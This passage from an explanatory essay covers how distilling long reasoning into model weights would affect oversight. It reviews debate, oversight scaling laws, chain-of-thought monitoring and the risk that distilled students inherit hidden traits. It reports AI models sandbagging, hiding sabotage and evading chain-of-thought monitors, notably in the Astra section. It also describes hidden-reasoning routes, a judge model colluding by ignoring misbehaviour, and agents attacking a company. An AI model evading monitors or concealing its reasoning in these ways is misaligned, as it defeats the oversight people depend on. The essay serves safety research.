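Testing whether distillation caused an improvement requires two models of the same size with the same pre-training, only one of which has learned from its own long reasoning. Both models must answer new problems immediately. Researchers have made similar comparisons with small open models, as Deng and colleagues did for multiplication. Only the companies that make the leading commercial models can run this test on them, because only those companies know the models' sizes and training histories.

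A company that had made the loop work might prefer to keep the method secret, so the lack of any announced success is weak evidence that the loop has failed. The products companies sell are somewhat better evidence. By the estimate above, a company could recover the cost of distilling a popular model after a few hundred million questions and save most of its inference costs from then on, yet companies still sell models that reason at length. They have some reason to tolerate long answers, since many customers pay by the token, but a competitor with equally good short answers could charge much less. The most likely explanation is that nobody can yet remove most of the reasoning on hard problems without losing accuracy.

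## What internalised reasoning does to oversight

The long answers that companies still pay for also help with oversight, because people and monitoring programs can read them. If the loop worked as Ord describes, much of that written reasoning would disappear, and overseers would have to judge a model by its final answers alone. Whether they could do that would depend on what other help they had.

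### Judging work with AI help

Suppose an AI system drafts a contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check all of it, but they could quickly judge a few suspicious lines found by a second system that looked for flaws. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use this example in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* to explain amplified oversight, a central part of Google DeepMind's safety plan. Their aim is for people to judge an AI system's answer as well as they would if they understood every reason behind it and could reflect on it without limit.

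IDA is one form of amplified oversight, but it also trains each new model to replace the old one on the overseer's team. Amplified oversight in general requires only a verdict on an answer. Developers can use that verdict to train a model by any method, without training a replacement for the judge or repeating the process. Shah and colleagues use amplified oversight to stop a model from exploiting flaws in how its developers score it. They rely on other methods to catch a model that behaves well in training but pursues a different goal in unfamiliar situations.

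The simplest form of help is a written critique. Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained a model to point out flaws in summaries, and its critiques helped people find them. McAleese and colleagues (2024) did the same for code, and people with the model caught more bugs than people working alone. But critiques can be wrong, and someone who can't judge the original work may not be able to judge a critique of it.

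In a debate, another copy of the model can answer the critique. Two copies argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which has won. Beth Barnes, who had studied debate at OpenAI, told Filan in an interview that debate and IDA both rely on a tree of questions like the one in HCH. IDA trains models to imitate the tree piece by piece, whereas a debate follows a single path through it. One debater supports an answer with smaller claims, the other picks the claim that looks weakest, and they continue until they reach something a person can check. If every claim splits into ten, there are ten billion claims at the bottom after ten splits, but the person follows only ten steps. If a capable opponent can't find a false claim, that is evidence for the whole tree.

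### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate fails when a false claim is too hard to find. Suppose a debater says that a very large number is prime because it has no divisor in any of 100 ranges. The number is actually the product of two large primes, so one of the 100 claims is false, but finding out which could take a computer longer than anyone can wait. The opponent has only a 1% chance of guessing the false one. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know which claim is false either. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

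*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes rules under which the opponent gives a probability for each claim and doesn't have to find the mistake. Even if the opponent rates each of the 100 claims 99% likely, those estimates imply that one of them is false on average, which is enough to reject an argument that needs all 100. The first debater can object that an estimate is too low, but must then defend that claim in the next round without knowing which claims are safe.

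Under these rules, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one. The guarantee covers only stable arguments, roughly those whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims. A true answer that depends on a long chain of claims, all of which must be true, may not qualify.

Experiments have been less encouraging than the theory. In most of those that Shah and colleagues review, the debaters can read a text but the judge sees only short quotations from it, as in Ought's film-review experiment. In two such studies, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave a weaker judge model the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly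 beat asking the judge directly. Rein (2024) found mostly negative results when models debated about code in front of people who couldn't program.

These studies also don't show what happens when the debaters are much more intelligent than the judge, because a judge who hasn't read the text can still reason as well as the debaters.

### Oversight across a growing gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied differences in ability more directly. They had language models play four games in which an overseer faces an opponent that tries to get past it. They rated each model separately in the two roles, then fitted lines relating these ratings to models' general Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. They used the lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger by that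 general rating.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify the hidden killer through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models have argued for opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

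Debate has the highest figure, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. More hopefully, judges improved with general ability, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the code game, ability helped attackers more than inspectors, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to spot. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are simple and that the models were only playing adversaries.

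The estimates allow for several steps of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. This is close to what Christiano's loop requires. The chance of success at each step comes from the same Elo formula as for the Go programs. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step.

In the example below, the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in both roles.

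| Number of steps | Overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent | Overseer has no such advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27.0% | 0.03% |

Intermediate steps make oversight worse unless the overseer has the advantage, and even then they help only until the extra chances of failure outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. In Christiano's scheme, amplification is meant to provide this advantage, since a person with many copies of the old model oversees a single new one. But in this example, oversight fails two times in three even with a large advantage.

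### The record that distillation removes

A model is easier to oversee if people can see how it reached its answer. When H asks M[2] ten questions while working on the town's flood question, the replies stand in for the work of 1,110 people. If those people had done the work, an auditor could read the record of any part of the tree and find, for example, that somebody had used house prices from the wrong year. M[2] gives the cost of the buyouts without producing that record.

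H could ask M[2] to defend the figure in a debate, and the supporting claims M[2] writes may be enough to establish whether the figure is right. But those claims would be a new argument, and M[2] may have reached the figure in a different way. H therefore can't determine from a good argument for a correct answer whether the model is pursuing some aim of its own. Amplified oversight is defined as requiring the model's actual reasons, and internalisation removes the most accessible evidence of them.

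Some reasons may also be impossible to put into an argument. Barnes gave the example of a rule of thumb that a model relies on because it worked throughout training. The other debater can't check this without going through the training data again. Shah and colleagues accept that a model may act on statistical patterns that have no short description, and say that oversight should somehow take these into account.

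*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for preserving written reasoning in language models. Its roughly 40 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They propose that a second program read each model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. Models caught exploiting a flaw in their training have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Developers usually reward the final answer, so training pushes a model to make its answer look good more than its reasoning.

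Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. Some tasks take more sequential steps than an ordinary transformer can perform without writing them out, so part of the calculation has to pass through the text. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This tendency is less dependable, because training could remove it or a model with information about the monitoring could suppress it.

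Internalisation weakens the stronger of these two reasons. Once a model learns to carry out a procedure silently, the procedure no longer has to appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models do more within their activations, and growth in silent ability of the kind Epoch AI reports would have this effect. Korbak and colleagues also warn that rewarding shorter reasoning might lead a model to leave out important steps. Companies already train for brevity to save money, so reasoning could become harder to monitor without anyone intending it.

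### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported a decline of this kind when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests undetected, and it sometimes hid acts of sabotage. The system card, a safety report published with the model, calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

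OpenAI points out that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, although a lower count is weaker evidence when a model has become better at avoiding flags. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument by Korbak and colleagues, since a model would still have to write out its reasoning on harder tasks.

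Critics also objected to part of Astra's design. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of the network runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, like the models in *Recurrent Self-Improvement*. This saves computation, but the repeated passes leave no readable text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the paper by Korbak and colleagues, defended the company's commitment to monitoring, and OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several critics worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further.

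Raschka, who writes about how language models work, argues that repeating layers adds hidden computation before each token, as a larger model would, rather than suppressing written reasoning. The model may then need fewer written steps. This is true of a single token, but *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a way for hidden reasoning to continue from one token to the next. Transformers store intermediate results for later tokens to use, and in some repeating designs, the early passes for a new token can read the results of late passes for earlier ones. A long hidden calculation could then continue while the model writes unrelated text. OpenAI has promised more details of Astra's architecture, which would help to show whether this could happen in Astra.

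Kahn reports that Pachocki also thinks monitoring could get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably stop doing the job OpenAI gives it. No public evidence shows that OpenAI distilled Astra's written reasoning into its weights, so Astra isn't a demonstration of Christiano's loop. But an overseer faces the same difficulty if a model learns in some other way to solve problems without writing out its reasoning.

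### Testing whether the text still matters

A chain of thought can look normal after the model has stopped relying on it. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three faults. The model may write a justification for an answer it has already chosen, use words as a private code, or reason silently while writing filler. Its tests alter the chain of thought and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes.

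| Change to the reasoning | Warning sign | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | The answer stays about as likely | Justification after the fact |
| Reword it without changing its meaning | The answer becomes much less likely | Private code |
| Replace it with reasoning about another problem | The answer stays about as likely | Silent reasoning |

They deliberately trained models to have each fault and report that the tests could tell them apart. They chose problems that a small model could rarely solve without written reasoning, because removing the reasoning from an easy problem makes little difference even in a healthy model.

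Self-distillation could accidentally teach a model to justify its answers after the fact, since Kim and colleagues' student models learned to write as though they already had the solution. STaR's hints carry the same risk.

All three tests measure whether the answer depends on the text, which doesn't guarantee that the text is complete. A model could use written arithmetic to plan a purchase but choose the seller for a reason it never mentions, and the arithmetic would pass every test. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) comes closer to addressing this problem by having a language model score whether readers can follow the reasoning and whether it covers what they would need to reach the answer. But a reader can't easily notice that a reason is missing if the answer doesn't seem to require it.

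Another approach is to calculate how much reasoning a model could do without showing it, regardless of how much it actually does. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on Google DeepMind's measure of how many sequential steps a network can perform without writing anything readable. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. This figure would reveal a design change such as repeated layers, but not distillation, because a student with the same design as its teacher has the same limit, even if it has learned to use far more of it.

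### Was the text ever a full record?

One might reply that overseers lose less through internalisation than it seems, because written reasoning never showed everything. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers described carrying the one, but it had used another method. Shah and colleagues cite several other studies in which the text misrepresented how a model reached its answer. Overseers who trust an unreliable record might even be more careful without it.

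Korbak and colleagues accept the premise but reject the conclusion. A monitor doesn't need a complete record to catch a model that writes down a plan to cheat. Shah and colleagues report that in experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025), monitors that read the chain of thought caught far more cheating than monitors that saw only the model's actions. Similarly, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face.

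An incomplete record is therefore useful for finding misbehaviour but is weak evidence that there is none. Korbak and colleagues make the same distinction, and warn against a false sense of safety when a task doesn't require written reasoning. The ability to find some misbehaviour this way is still worth protecting, because the other methods also have serious gaps.

### What could take its place

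Interpretability would be the most direct substitute for reading a model's written reasoning, since it examines the computation itself. Researchers have found hidden intermediate steps and some plans in trained networks, but nobody can yet read a model's activations as reliably as a monitor reads text. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training another model to translate unreadable reasoning into text, though someone would then have to check the translation. The paper also proposes testing what harm a model could do without written reasoning, because a model that can't do anything dangerous without it is less of a concern.

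Developers could also keep the slow system to check the fast one. Suppose the fast model writes 1,000 tokens per answer and the slow one 10,000. Checking one answer in 50 adds only 20% to the tokens generated. If one answer in 1,000 has a serious flaw that the slow system always detects, the checks will find the first case after about 50,000 answers on average. That is good enough for recurring mistakes that people can correct, but the slow system would have to check every action that could do irreparable damage before it is taken.

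The two systems may share blind spots if one learned from the other, and their agreement does little to show why the fast model gave its answer. Shah and colleagues suggest using the previous generation of models as judges, if developers already trust it. Long reasoning could partly make up for the older model's weakness, but a student can still become too capable for its overseer, as Hubinger pointed out.

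A judge might also have bad aims and ignore misbehaviour on purpose. To protect the other model, it would have to do this consistently. If it reported a certain kind of misbehaviour half the time, the chance of ten cases all going unreported would be about one in 1,000. Developers can therefore plant known failures among the real answers and see whether the judge reports them, as long as it can't tell which ones they planted.

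Another possibility is to judge each step as well as the result. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a coding agent for steps that an overseer approved of, not for their later consequences. According to Shah and colleagues, this prevented the agent from learning to write tests that its own programs could pass too easily. The method is close to Christiano's idea that H should score each answer immediately.

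Judging a model's reasoning steps works only if those steps are still visible. Rewarding reasoning that looks good can also backfire. Liu and colleagues note that Baker and colleagues found that when training penalised openly bad intentions in the chain of thought, models learned to hide them and kept misbehaving. Korbak and colleagues think some training on individual steps might still make models safer overall, even if it made them slightly harder to monitor. It is still unknown which effect is larger.

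### What else a student inherits

Distillation can also pass on traits that the training examples don't appear to contain. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that broke the required format and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies passed to students in the same way, including through examples of written reasoning. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

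A short calculation shows why a shared origin matters. Suppose both models start with weights θ, and the teacher acquires a trait through a small change, d. For each input x, let J(x) be the matrix that describes how the outputs change when the weights change slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J(x)d. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

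s = η Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)d,

where η is a small positive number. The part of this movement that points in the direction of the teacher's change is proportional to

s·d = η Σ |J(x)d|²,

which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any subject therefore never moves the student away from the trait, to a first approximation, and usually moves it closer. If the student started with different weights, it would have a different J, and the sum could come out positive or negative. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version.

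*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee et al., 2025) shows that distillation can pass on a model's behaviour without passing on its hidden abilities. Developers can train a model to stop showing an unwanted ability, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, but a little further training usually brings it back because the ability is still in the weights. Lee and colleagues trained a new network with random weights to imitate a model treated this way. The new network learned the wanted behaviour but not the hidden ability, which was much harder to restore. Starting from random weights takes a lot of computation, so they also tried adding noise to a copy of the treated model and repairing it by distillation. At its strongest setting, this gave about the same protection as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation.

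The two results are compatible because the owl experiments used students with the same starting weights as their teachers, while Lee and colleagues deliberately removed or damaged what the weights already held. The choice of starting weights therefore matters in every round of the loop. Training M[n+1] from M[n], or from the same base model, is fast and takes little compute, but it can also let hidden traits pass from teacher to student. If one round introduced such a trait, removing suspicious answers from the training data might not stop it from reaching later models. Neither study tested how a trait grows or fades over many rounds.

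Training each round's student from scratch would close that route and could leave suppressed abilities behind, but it would take far more computation and remove much of the speed that Ord expects from the loop. The new student would also still learn anything that the amplified system's answers reveal, such as a dangerous procedure that a team of copies had worked out from harmless-looking subquestions. Useful abilities could be lost as well. If the training answers never contain written reasoning or admissions of doubt, the student has no examples of them to learn from, and later overseers will have less to read.
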